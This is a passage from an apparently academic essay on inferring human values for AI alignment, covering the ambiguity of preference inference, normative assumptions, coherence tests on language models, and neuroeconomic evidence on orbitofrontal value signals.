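| on | calm | refrains | wants to refrain, succeeds | wants to refrain, succeeds |
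| on | stressed | smokes | wants to refrain, fails | wants to smoke, succeeds |
| off | calm | smokes | wants to smoke, succeeds | wants to smoke, succeeds |
| off | stressed | refrains | wants to smoke, fails | wants to refrain, succeeds |

Both readings are correct in every row, including the two that never occur in Leo's life, so both pass Chalmers's test of what the system would do in states it hasn't entered. They are also about the same length, because each needs one reversal, which A puts in the planner and B puts in the reward function. The criterion of instrumental rationality separates them and selects B.

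Seeing the wiring rules out a reading on which G has nothing to do with what Leo wants, because changing G changes what the device does. It would also let us distinguish this device from one that has no G and smokes whenever S is on, even though the two behave identically while G stays on. But we can't tell from the wiring whether the reversal belongs to Leo's values or to his weakness.

Compression can better distinguish the two readings when the device controls more of Leo's behavior. Suppose G also controls whether he buys nicotine patches, what he tells his doctor, and whether he avoids friends who smoke. Reading A explains all of this with one desire and one weakness, while reading B requires several unrelated desires. As with the change of ends in hockey, the natural division makes the description shorter here.

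Unfortunately, the wrapper that made Ben rational works here too. We can suppose that Leo values doing whatever reading A predicts, and treat all the steps inside him as part of working out what he values. This adds a few bits once, whereas A gets a penalty for an irrational choice every time Leo gives in. Over a lifetime of mistakes, those penalties would far outweigh the extra bits, so a program that rewards rationality would favor the wrapper.

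Ku's utility functions rank outcomes, so she could exclude preferences for particular acts in particular situations. That would eliminate R_π, but also some values that people appear to have, such as keeping a promise even when breaking it would lead to the same result.

A better restriction might be that utilities stay fixed while beliefs change. If someone tells Leo that his cigarettes contain no nicotine, he may stop reaching for them. The wrapper has to treat this as a change in his values, whereas an ordinary reading treats it as a change in his beliefs. Armstrong makes a similar proposal, that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs. The restriction excludes many wrappers, but reading B survives, since stress isn't a belief and a person might reasonably want a cigarette only on bad days.

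### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumption" for an assumption about someone's reward function or planner that we can't deduce from observing that person. By this definition, instrumental rationality, ambition, any limit on the content of utility functions, and the weights that combine those functions are all normative assumptions. Ku could accept this and still defend her criteria, because *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* presents them as part of a philosophical theory of mental content, and we wouldn't expect to read a theory of what "preference" means off the brain. She can still argue for that theory, but the theorem means she can't defend the criteria by saying they only describe what is in the brain.

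*Normative assumptions* describes such an assumption in terms of probability. Suppose we think the greedy and ordinary readings of Leo are equally likely, and then hear him say "I wish I hadn't smoked that". Both readings predict this, because a planner or reward function that fits his policy must also fit his speech, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. A normative assumption adds a further update. If we decide that expressions of regret are usually sincere reports of a mistake, we might multiply the odds of the ordinary reading by 10. Starting with odds of 10 to 1 for the ordinary reading would have the same effect.

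Inverse reinforcement learning also gets its positive results from assumptions about the planner. One common assumption is that people are noisily rational, so that they choose better actions more often. In symbols,

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β × (value of a − value of b)),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose Leo refrains 73% of the time when calm. If β is 1, refraining is worth 1 more than smoking. If β is 2, it is worth 0.5 more, and if β is −1, smoking is worth 1 more. The data fix only β times the difference in value. Researchers take β to be positive, which seems obviously right for most people most of the time. But if Leo smokes 88% of the time when stressed, a machine that assumes a positive β everywhere will infer that he values smoking then. A systematic weakness looks the same as a desire.

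Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study people who make one-off choices between two options under uncertainty. Ben's table illustrates how uncertainty can help us infer preferences. If every forecast were certain, he would take his umbrella on rainy days when wearing the £20 clothes and leave it when wearing the £10 clothes, so we could infer only that carrying it bothers him as much as losing between £10 and £20. With forecasts in steps of 10%, he leaves it at an expected loss of £10 and takes it at £12, which narrows the range to between £10 and £12. We still have to assume that he weighs expected losses and that his choice with the £40 suit was a slip.

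A normative assumption can be much simpler than the values it helps identify. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short program that scans an agent's code for three things: a component that scores histories, a component that chooses actions using those scores, and a guarantee that the agent acts this way. If it finds all three, it returns the first component as the agent's reward function; otherwise it returns zero. The scanner could be a few pages long and still recover a reward function that fills a library. It will fail on some agents, because no program can verify such properties of all possible code. It would also return zero for a human brain, which has no separate component of this kind. The post expresses hope for a more elaborate scanner with built-in assumptions about how humans in particular work.

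Ku's program can be seen as an attempt at that scanner that uses general philosophical principles instead of facts about human psychology. This choice makes the program elegant but may also make it vulnerable to the greedy pair. If the scanner were built using the fact that people often act against their own wishes under stress, there would be a reason to choose reading A.

### How many assumptions we need

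People interpret one another all the time and usually agree fairly well about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation. *Figuring out what Alice wants* concludes that the problem is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because we could extract the assumptions people already use and give them to the AI.

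Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic version of how this might go. In the optimistic version, we label a few examples for the AI, perhaps telling it that a particular case of anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational. This gives it a rough idea of the difference between a bias and a preference, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels. Without the labels, it would have no reason to believe what it read, and could treat everything people write as more behaviour to predict, as we treat a dishonest politician's speeches.

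In the pessimistic version, a few labels aren't enough, because the brain doesn't separate preferences from biases. Anchoring is formally much closer to a taste than to hindsight bias or racial bias, and the moral concern with purity reuses some of the machinery of disgust. An AI that learned its categories from a few clear examples might then misclassify everything less like those examples. Making the AI more intelligent wouldn't fix this, just as even AIXI would misclassify images if we gave it the wrong labels. Copying the part of the brain that interprets other people wouldn't necessarily help either, since that part may be equally hard to separate from the rest.

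Armstrong later illustrated the danger with an alien anthropologist who believes that people are sincere when they speak publicly and with strong emotion, and that calm private remarks are a social convention. If we calmly tell her in private that she has it backwards, she politely ignores us. If we stage an emotional public announcement instead, it sounds strange, and she refines her theory to exclude it. One commenter thought she could find her mistake by choosing a fact that people have a motive to lie about and checking whether their public or private statements are more often true. This is a good test for statements about the world, but it doesn't extend easily to statements about what people value, because she can check those only against more statements and behaviour.

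In the discussion of the two scenarios, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Leo may smoke and also say that he would rather someone stopped him. If the same preferences lie behind his actions and his approval but the biases differ, comparing the two should reveal some of the biases. Racial bias, for instance, often affects what people do more than what they would endorse. Martin accepted that we would still need to label some cases as biases, but hoped that we would need fewer. His method assumes that preferences differ less than biases do between action and approval. Approval also appeals to Ku because it is close to the higher-order standards she wants to find.

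### Goals in artificial networks

Researchers can examine artificial agents more thoroughly than brains, so these agents are useful for testing such ideas. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examines whether large language models only repeat opinions or have coherent values that shape their decisions. It checks whether a single consistent utility function can account for a model's choices across many scenarios. Its main finding is that more capable models appear to have more coherent preferences.

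Coherence is a demanding test. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, which gives about 35 trillion ways to choose one outcome from each pair. Only 3.6 million of these, about one in 10 million, agree with some ranking of the outcomes. A model that chose at random would almost never pass, so a model that comes close must contain some pattern, and its utility function would be a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

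A utility function fitted to a model's choices is still a description of its behaviour, and fitting it assumes that the model picks what it prefers, perhaps with some noise. If the model reliably picked what it disliked, its choices would be just as coherent, but the fitted function would have the wrong sign. That is far-fetched, but a more realistic possibility is that the model imitates a consistent character from its training text, and answers questions about its preferences without being disposed to act on them elsewhere. Coherent answers don't distinguish this from having goals, so we would have to test whether the same utilities predict what the model does when it carries out a task.

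*Utility Engineering* also suggests that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to steer AI systems as they become more autonomous, which is a reason to look for values inside the network. The short scanner for reward functions probably wouldn't find them. When engineers train a network with rewards, the reward function is normally part of the training program, and the network contains only the resulting policy. Researchers can instead train a second, smaller model to predict utilities from the network's internal activity. But Sutter and colleagues aligned an algorithm with language models that had random weights, so successful prediction alone doesn't show that the network uses the utilities the smaller model finds. Researchers would also have to change those supposed utilities inside the network and see whether its choices change to match.

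Even that experiment would not answer the question raised by Leo's device, because both readings predict that changing G alters what he does. Engineers who design an agent know whether they intended the reversal as part of its goal or whether it is a fault, but a trained network, like a brain, has no such design to consult.

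## Whether brains contain a utility function that could be read

A scanner can find a reward function inside an agent only if one part of the agent scores outcomes and the rest acts on the scores. Many neuroscientists think the brain has a part like this. For more than twenty years, researchers in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, have recorded signals that rise and fall with how much an animal or a person wants something. If one of these signals were a utility function, Ku's program would have a physical place to start, and we could compare what Leo does with what his brain scores highest.

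To count as a utility function, a brain signal would have to put different kinds of goods on one scale, so that we could use it to work out how much tea someone would give up for an hour's sleep. It should give an option the same score whatever else is available, or at least a score we know how to convert. It should also help cause the person's choices. People look longer at things they like, so a signal that only controlled attention would also rise with value, without being the utility function.

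Economists don't usually claim that the brain contains a utility signal. Milton Friedman compared people making choices to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had worked out the geometry of each shot, although he hasn't. On this view, a utility function is a convenient summary of what someone chooses. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that neuroeconomists have generally taken utility more literally and expected to find it in the brain. They think this assumption has distorted how the field interprets its data.

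### Monkeys choosing between juices

The best evidence for a value signal comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded single neurons there while two monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts. A monkey might prefer one drop of grape juice to one drop of apple, but choose four drops of apple over one of grape. If it chooses equally often between one drop of grape and three of apple, a drop of grape is worth three times as much to it as a drop of apple. The experimenter can therefore measure value separately from the volume of juice.

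Of the 931 neurons, 505 (54%) changed their firing with the offers. Fewer than 5% responded to where the juices appeared on the screen or which way the monkey moved its eyes. Some cells, which Padoa-Schioppa and Assad called "offer value" cells, followed the value of one particular juice on offer. Others followed the value of the juice the monkey chose, and others followed which juice it chose. The region therefore seems to hold both the inputs to a decision and its result.

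These signals depend on what the animal wants as well as what is in front of it. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes early studies in which orbitofrontal neurons responded less to an odour once the monkey had drunk its fill of the associated juice. In experiments from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, monkeys drank mixtures of blackcurrant and grape juice until they tired of grape. They would then give up less blackcurrant to get more grape, and the neurons' responses shifted in the same way.

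Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex also show some of the stability a utility function would need. In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) offered monkeys three juices in different pairings. A cell's response to one juice usually didn't depend on which other juice was on offer.

These findings show only that the neurons' activity correlates with value. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues tested whether it affects choices by electrically stimulating the region in three monkeys. The cells for the two juices lie side by side, so an electrode can't excite only the ones for grape. The researchers therefore relied on range adaptation, the tendency of an offer value cell to adjust its firing to span the range of values the animal has recently encountered.

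Suppose that in today's trials the apple offers are worth between 0 and 6 units to the monkey, and the grape offers between 0 and 10. Extra firing that covers 5% of a cell's range then counts as 0.3 units of apple but 0.5 units of grape. Stimulating both groups of cells equally should therefore push the monkey towards grape, the juice with the wider range. If ρ is how many drops of juice B are worth one drop of juice A, the predicted change is

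δρ = (δr / Δr) × (ΔV_A − ΔV_B) / u_B,

where δr is the extra firing, Δr is the cells' full range of firing, ΔV_A and ΔV_B are the ranges of value on offer, and u_B is the value of one drop of B. With A as grape, B as apple and u_B equal to 1, we get 0.05 × (10 − 6) = 0.2. A monkey that had treated a drop of grape as worth two of apple would now treat it as worth 2.2.

Two of the monkeys completed 97 sessions, with a current of 50 microamps on roughly half the trials. Across sessions, the shift in preference correlated with the difference in range at about 0.34. This modest effect accounts for about 12% of the variation between sessions, although uneven stimulation would have weakened it. Habit could also explain the correlation, because the monkeys already tended to choose the juice with the wider range more often, and stimulation might have confused them and made them fall back on that tendency.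 But in 31 sessions where they chose the two juices about equally often, the correlation was higher, at about 0.45.

When the monkeys saw two offers one after the other, a stronger current of 100 microamps or more during either offer made them favour the other one (29 sessions with stimulation during the first offer, 25 during the second). Stimulation during the second offer also made their choices more erratic, which Ballesta and colleagues took as a sign that it disrupted the comparison between the two.

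A referee drew the opposite conclusion in the *Peer Review File* (2020), arguing that if the region were comparing the offers at that moment, it should also have been holding the first offer's value, and the current should have disturbed both values. Ballesta and colleagues replied that some other mechanism might store the first value, and that they didn't claim to settle where the comparison takes place. A later study from the same laboratory, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison without altering the offer values. For Ku's purposes, it matters more that the current changed the monkeys' choices in the direction expected if the cells encode value. A signal for attention alone would not obviously have produced that effect.

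### A common currency in human brains

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in healthy people, so most human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate the activity of very large groups of neurons. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues in which activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much participants would pay for money gambles, trinkets and snacks. This region lies in the middle of the lower frontal lobes and overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* lists similar findings for smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. In one of these studies, activity in the region tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for a look at an attractive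 face.

Levy and Glimcher pooled 13 such studies in "The root of all value" (2012) and concluded that this part of the brain represents different rewards on a common scale. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) did a meta-analysis of 206 studies. In some regions, such as the anterior insula, activity rose with value in some studies and fell with it in others, which might mean that these regions respond to anything important, good or bad. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, activity mostly rose with value, both when people were deciding and when they received the result, and for both money and rewards like food.

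These meta-analyses show where activity peaks but not how closely it follows value, and studies that find no peak add nothing to the count. Tasks also vary widely between laboratories. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, worried that this could affect which regions seem to matter, and restricted their own meta-analysis to auctions in which people do best by bidding exactly what a thing is worth to them.

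The brain regions that respond to value are also involved in other mental activity. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, compared 466 imaging experiments and found considerable overlap between these regions and the default mode network, which is active when people rest or let their minds wander. If the central part of Ana's ventromedial prefrontal cortex becomes more active, she might be valuing something, or her mind might be wandering.

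### What else the signals could be

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can work out values when it has to, but deny that it does so by default. They define value strictly, as an item's worth on a single scale, independent of the alternatives. A signal can correlate with value in this sense but represent something else, because better rewards also attract attention, raise arousal, make movements more vigorous and prompt learning, all of which change activity in the supposed value regions.

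The neurons might also represent which item is on offer. Suppose a task uses three juices, and a group of neurons responds to each with its own arbitrary pattern of firing. By chance, some neurons will fire most for the best juice and least for the worst, while others will do the reverse. An experimenter looking for value will find both kinds, along with many neurons that fit neither, which is roughly what recordings from the region show. Kennerley, Behrens and Wallis found that many prefrontal neurons used such opposite codes for value, so averaging over all of them made the value signal disappear. This is also a reason to be cautious about fMRI, which can't separate neighbouring neurons.

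Hayden and Niv propose a test that an arbitrary code would probably fail. If neurons encode value, their response to two separate offers of 0.05 ml of juice, presented together for the first time, should resemble their response to one offer of 0.10 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had tried this. The Schultz laboratory found orbitofrontal neurons that responded alike to different juice mixtures the monkeys liked equally, which comes fairly close but doesn't test whether two values add up.

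A common scale must also cover rewards that differ more than two juices do. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, let monkeys give up some water to learn early whether a gamble had paid off, though the information couldn't change the result. The monkeys traded water against information consistently, so they must have combined the two somewhere, but the orbitofrontal neurons showed no systematic tendency to do so. In 2024, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues reported finding the combined signal in the lateral habenula, a small, evolutionarily old structure near the centre of the brain, and showed that it influenced the monkeys' decisions. Their result supports the existence of integrated value but weakens the case for reading it from the orbitofrontal cortex.

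### Scores that depend on the alternatives

Hayden and Niv cite one of the first studies of the orbitofrontal cortex as evidence against a common scale of value. Neurons there responded weakly to a reward when the monkey could also get a better one, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports many neurons that encoded the difference in value between two options once the second appeared. A difference is already the result of a comparison, so Hayden and Niv ask where the compared values came from.

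Range adaptation explains some of this. A cell that fires at most 20 spikes a second would fire 12 for a juice worth 3 units when values range from 0 to 5, but only 6 when they range from 0 to 10. In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) found that changing the range changed how steeply the cells' firing rose with value but didn't change the monkeys' preferences, so some later part of the circuit must correct for it. Anyone reading values from the cells would have to make the same correction. The stable responses to three juices are compatible with this, because the pairings in that experiment changed from trial to trial while the overall range stayed the same.

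Divisive normalization is a more troublesome kind of dependence, because it can affect choices. In this model, the brain divides the value of each option by a total that includes all the options:

R_i = K × V_i / (σ + V_1 + V_2 + … + V_n),

where R_i is the neural response to option i, V_i is its value, K sets the maximum response and σ is a constant. Take K = 100 and σ = 2, and three options worth 10, 8 and 5.

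| Options available | Response to A (value 10) | Response to B (value 8) | Response to C (value 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 40 | – |
| A, B and C | 40 | 32 | 20 |

Neural responses are noisy. Suppose that on one occasion noise adds 9 to B's response. Without C, A still wins by 50 to 49. With C available, B wins by 41 to 40. Adding C has changed the choice between A and B, although C was not chosen and the values of A and B stayed the same.

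Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported in 2013 that monkeys and people chose less accurately between two good options when a third became more valuable, as the model predicts. Gluth and colleagues failed to replicate the human result in two preregistered experiments published in 2020. Even if the model is right, it may not undermine Ku's proposal. Every response in a set has the same denominator, so A's response is 1.25 times B's in both rows of the table, and a reader who knew the formula could recover the relative values. The extra choices of B would then look like the result of noise in the decision process rather than a preference for B.

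### Choosing without scores

A brain might also choose well without containing utilities that could be recovered. Hayden and Niv describe an "actor-critic" learner, a standard design in machine learning that some neuroscientists think the basal ganglia implement. One module, the critic, learns how much reward to expect in a situation as a whole. If an action turns out better than expected, the other module, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat it. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor's weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses perfectly, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

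People sometimes behave as though they had learned in this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015), participants learned which of two symbols won money more often and which of two others lost money less often. When they then had to choose between the worse winning symbol and the better losing one, they tended to pick the losing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair. Anyone who had kept a running total of money for each symbol would have picked the winning symbol.

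Many psychologists think that people often choose by comparing options directly, without computing a value for each. Someone choosing between two flats, for instance, might compare them on price, size and location and take the one that is better on more of these. In "Does the brain calculate value?", Vlaev and colleagues (2011) arrange theories of choice on a spectrum, from those in which the brain computes a value for each option and picks the highest to those in which it only compares options. They argue that the evidence has moved psychologists towards the comparison end.

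| Flat | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | best | middle | worst |
| Y | worst | best | middle |
| Z | middle | worst | best |

By this rule, Y beats X on size and location, Z beats Y on price and location, and X beats Z on price and size. No utility function can produce these choices, since it would have to value Y above X, Z above Y, and X above Z. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* denies, on the basis of such cases, that there is a universal scale of value. It argues that we can compare things only with respect to a particular aim, which changes with our situation.

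Ku's program looks for decision algorithms with utility functions, so it would have to model someone with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) as having a consistent ranking but making mistakes. That might be a fair description if the circles are rare. But if the brain routinely compares options one feature at a time, a utility function will be a poor compression of what it does, and the program may have to assign rankings the person never had.

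### How much the replies recover

Hayden and Niv also raise an objection of principle, which they call the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". Researchers identify value neurons by showing that their activity follows an animal's preferences, but preferences can change for reasons unrelated to what a thing is worth, such as someone drawing attention to it. To tell value neurons from preference neurons, researchers would have to find cases where value and preference differ, and they have no measure of value except preference.

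In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, Shi and colleagues (2022) claim that neural recordings can avoid the circularity of judging choices by values inferred from those same choices. Their monkeys chose between the same juices offered either together or one after the other. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys chose less consistently and favoured both the second offer and the juice they generally preferred. The recordings suggested different origins for these effects. The inconsistency was associated with weaker offer value signals, the bias towards the second offer arose during the comparison, and the bias towards the preferred juice appeared only late in the trial, after the comparison. By the neural measure of value, all three effects reduced the value the monkeys obtained.

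This is the sort of result Ku needs. An observer with only the choices might conclude that the monkeys enjoy getting the second option they see, just as Ben might enjoy risking his suit. The recordings support calling it a mistake, but only because Shi and colleagues judge choices against the offer value cells. Those cells got their label because their activity matched ordinary choices, and trusting them over the monkey when the two disagree is a normative assumption, though a fairly natural one.

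The causal evidence from other animals is also less consistent. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, having earlier switched off the outer part. Neither changed how the rats chose between foods. Switching off the middle part did disrupt a task in which the rats had to work harder for each new reward, so the method was working. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, however, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues found that inactivating a nearby area badly disrupted mice's choices between juices. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the striatum to make economic choices.

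Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex mainly represents how a task or environment is structured, and that animals don't need it for options whose value they have already experienced. If so, value appears there because it is one of the things the structure predicts.

Even in monkeys, the link from cells to choices is hard to see without stimulation. If offer value cells drive decisions, a random rise in their firing should sway a close decision. Padoa-Schioppa (2013), in *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions*, found that close decisions didn't reflect such fluctuations. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in *Neuronal variability in orbitofrontal cortex during economic decisions*, report that the correlation between these cells and the choice is small, and that its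 size also depends on how much of their noise the cells share. The cells could still drive decisions together, just as independent votes decide a large election even though hardly any single vote predicts the result.

Recent work has tended to find value signals in more places. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice*, a 2024 study of monkeys, found cells in the brain's taste area that encoded the flavour, quantity and subjective value of the chosen juice. Kennerley and colleagues had already found that cells in the anterior cingulate cortex used a unified code for value across several features of a choice, while orbitofrontal cells encoded value relative to recent choices. Anyone trying to read a utility function from a brain would have to decide which signal to use whenever they ranked two options differently.

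### Wanting and liking

The signals may conflict even on whether a reward is good. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "wanting", the pull that makes an animal pursue a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of their brain will starve unless fed, but they still lick their lips as other rats do when a sugar solution reaches their tongues. Mice bred to have too much dopamine work harder for sweet food without showing more pleasure when they eat it.

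Hayden and Niv note that economic value, as revealed by choice, covers only wanting. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* likewise notes that "subjective value" in economics means what someone chooses, not what they consciously enjoy. *Economic and social values in the brain* further divides value signals into the value people experience, the value they have learned to anticipate and the value that guides a decision.

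When Leo is stressed, seeing a cigarette packet may set off a strong wanting signal, and a program that picked whichever signal best predicted his behaviour would infer that he values smoking. A program that read his liking signal might show that he barely enjoys it. Neither program would detect his view that he ought to stop, which belongs to his higher-order standards.

### From juice to moral standards

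The largest gap in this evidence is between a taste for grape juice and a view about how to live. But according to WashU Medicine, Padoa-Schioppa suspects that people use the same circuit to choose a juice as to choose a career or a spouse.

The few studies that look beyond consumer goods are not encouraging. In *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, researchers scanned people as they considered four categories of goods, one of them proposals to protect the environment. Across all the categories together, activity in the usual regions followed people's preferences, but for the environmental proposals alone, it didn't correlate with what people said they would pay. This may be because surveys about public goods measure people's stated values badly, or because people judge such proposals by a different process from the one they use for snacks.

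*Do Political and Economic Choices Rely on Common Neural Substrates* began with 27 papers on politics and the brain. Only a minority measured value in a way that allowed a comparison, and few of the activity peaks they reported fell within the regions known to be involved in economic choice. The question remains open because so few studies addressed it.

Even a signal that tracked all of Ana's preferences, from tea to environmental policy, would rank only outcomes. Ku's program also has to find higher-order standards, such as Ana's rule about unexamined preferences. None of these experiments tested for such standards, and it is hard to see how an experiment on monkeys could.

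Some economists would say that the whole enterprise rests on a confusion. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008) that economic theories are about choices and make no claims about the brain, so no discovery about neurons could refute them. In their sense, a preference is a pattern of choice. That definition is reasonable in economics, but Ku can't use it, because then nobody could ever choose against their own preferences, and Leo's trouble would be ruled out by definition. She needs a psychological notion of preference, which means she can't use the economists' clear rule for measuring preferences.

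Ku doesn't need to find a utility signal in any one place in the brain. Dennett describes a chess program designer who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful and accurate, although no line of the program's code stated such a rule. A decision algorithm could likewise describe Ana's whole brain well even if no group of her neurons carried her utilities. But a localised signal would have helped to narrow down the possible readings, and without one Ku has to rely more heavily on compression and charity.

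### Proposals to learn values from neuroscience

A few researchers have nonetheless suggested that AI safety should draw on the neuroscience of value. In "Mammalian Value Systems" (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay propose starting with the emotional systems that humans share with other mammals, such as those behind care, fear and play. They describe human values as these inherited systems reworked by human thought and culture. An AI that knew about the inherited systems would have less to infer from people's behavior. In a later paper with Adam Safron, they recommend first checking which findings in the field hold up, since many results in psychology and neuroscience have failed to replicate. The trouble over divisive normalization suggests this is good advice.

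*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, surveys a wider range of ways brain research might make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning processes work to reduce. This would avoid some of Hayden and Niv's objections, because they concede that even a brain that learns actions directly, with no stored values, needs some reward to learn from. Unlike most trained artificial networks, a brain has to contain its reward function, so in principle someone could find it there.

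Steven Byrnes, who had asked Armstrong whether a perfect brain model would reveal someone's preferences, has the most detailed proposal of this kind. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out knowing very little, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies innate drives and rewards. He hopes researchers can work out the circuits behind human social instincts, such as compassion, so that engineers could build something like them into an AI.

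Byrnes isn't trying to read off what a particular adult values, and his division explains why that would be harder. The steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem, but a person can come to want things that the training signal wouldn't reward and avoid things that it would. Most people who have never tried heroin don't want to, although their brains would reward them for taking it. Ana's dislike of animals in pain may have begun with an innate response to the sound of distress. But she learned her rule about unexamined preferences from that response, many others, and everything that has happened to her since, so a complete map of her hypothalamus wouldn't show us what the rule is.

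## How states inside the brain come to be about the world

Even if the program found Ana's rule about unexamined preferences, the rule would appear only as a pattern among states, with no label showing which of them concern pigs. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* therefore divides the work into two stages. The program first identifies the syntax of a person's mental content, which consists of the states that act as beliefs and preferences and the rules that connect them. It then works out the semantics, or what those states are about. The first stage might show that Ana has a degree of belief of 0.9 in state 17 and gives state 18 a utility of −50. That could be enough to predict what she does, but an AI meant to help her would also have to identify which event to prevent.

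### From sensations to a fire

Ku starts with sense data, the simplest states, which refer only to their own occurrence. A sensation of warmth means roughly "this is happening", so it can't be false. She builds all other contents from logical and causal combinations of sense data. Here is one way to build "there is a fire nearby":

1. Ana has four sensations: an orange flicker, warmth, a crackling sound and a smoky smell. Each refers to itself.
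2. Logic combines them into contents such as "flicker and warmth" or "crackling without the smell", which are still only about sensations.
3. A causal model adds "something is causing the flicker, the warmth, the crackling and the smell".
4. Further causal relations narrow this down. The thing turns wood to ash, for example, and it stops when someone pours water on it. Wood, ash and water need similar constructions of their own.
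5. "Nearby" comes from what Ana expects her own movements to do. A few steps in one direction would make the warmth painful.

In the third step, the content comes to refer to something outside Ana's head. Ku argues that a brain achieves this by reasoning in the right way, for instance by following the rules of Pearl's causal models. If Ana closes her eyes, the flicker stops, but she doesn't expect to feel any cooler. If she pours water on the logs, she expects all four sensations to stop. These expectations are easy to explain if she believes the sensations have a common cause. If she believed that the flicker caused the warmth, she would expect to cool down when she shut her eyes.

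In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap similarly tried to construct the concepts of science from elementary experiences. W. V. Quine objected that Carnap never managed to define "is at", as in "this colour is at that place", in terms of experience and logic. Ku can also use causation, which helps, but the fifth step is still crude. A small fire close by and a large one further off might both become painful after the same number of steps. To tell them apart, Ana needs many other expectations about space, and a separate definition of "nearby" probably could not capture them all.

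An alternative is to define many terms at once. Philosophers call this Ramsification, after Frank Ramsey, and David Lewis developed it further. We collect everything a theory claims using its new terms, and let the terms refer to whatever makes the claims true. Suppose Ana believes that fire causes warmth, fire makes smoke, smoke causes the smell, fire turns wood to ash, and smoke is always grey. If "fire" refers to combustion and "smoke" to the particles it releases, four of the five claims are true. If all five had to be true, nothing would count as smoke, because smoke is sometimes black. Kaarel Hänni wrote the post on finding a model's concepts "by their shape" for a team that included Ku. He credits one of her talks with the only version of Ramsification he knew that allows for error.

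### Intension and extension

Ku separates what a concept refers to from the rule that determines its reference. Her example is the concepts "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which may well apply to exactly the same animals. If so, they have the same extension, the set of things a concept picks out in the actual world. But they differ in meaning, because they could have applied to different animals. The table compares our world with one where pigs have hearts but no kidneys, and clean their blood through their skin.

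| World | Creature with a heart | Creature with a kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Ours | people, dogs, pigs | people, dogs, pigs |
| Pigs without kidneys | people, dogs, pigs | people, dogs |

Each column describes part of an intension, a function that takes a possible world and returns what the concept picks out there.

Ku needs intensions to explain behaviour. A vet uses a stethoscope to find out whether an animal has a heart, but not whether it has kidneys, even if the two concepts have the same extension. Ana will also run from smoke she takes for a fire, whether it comes from burning wood or a stage machine. The difference is outside her brain and can't affect her legs until some signal reaches her. Ku says that explaining her behaviour by what she actually refers to could look like "spooky action at a distance".

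To compare people's values, however, she needs extensions, meaning the things their concepts refer to. Ana's concept of fire involves the causes of her sensations, and Ben's involves the causes of his, so their preferences about the same fire use different descriptions of it. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the program first represents each person's values in their brain's own expressions and then replaces these with the events they refer to. It can then detect that Ana and Ben both want to prevent the same fire, which it must do before it can combine their values.

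### Twin Earth and the thermostat

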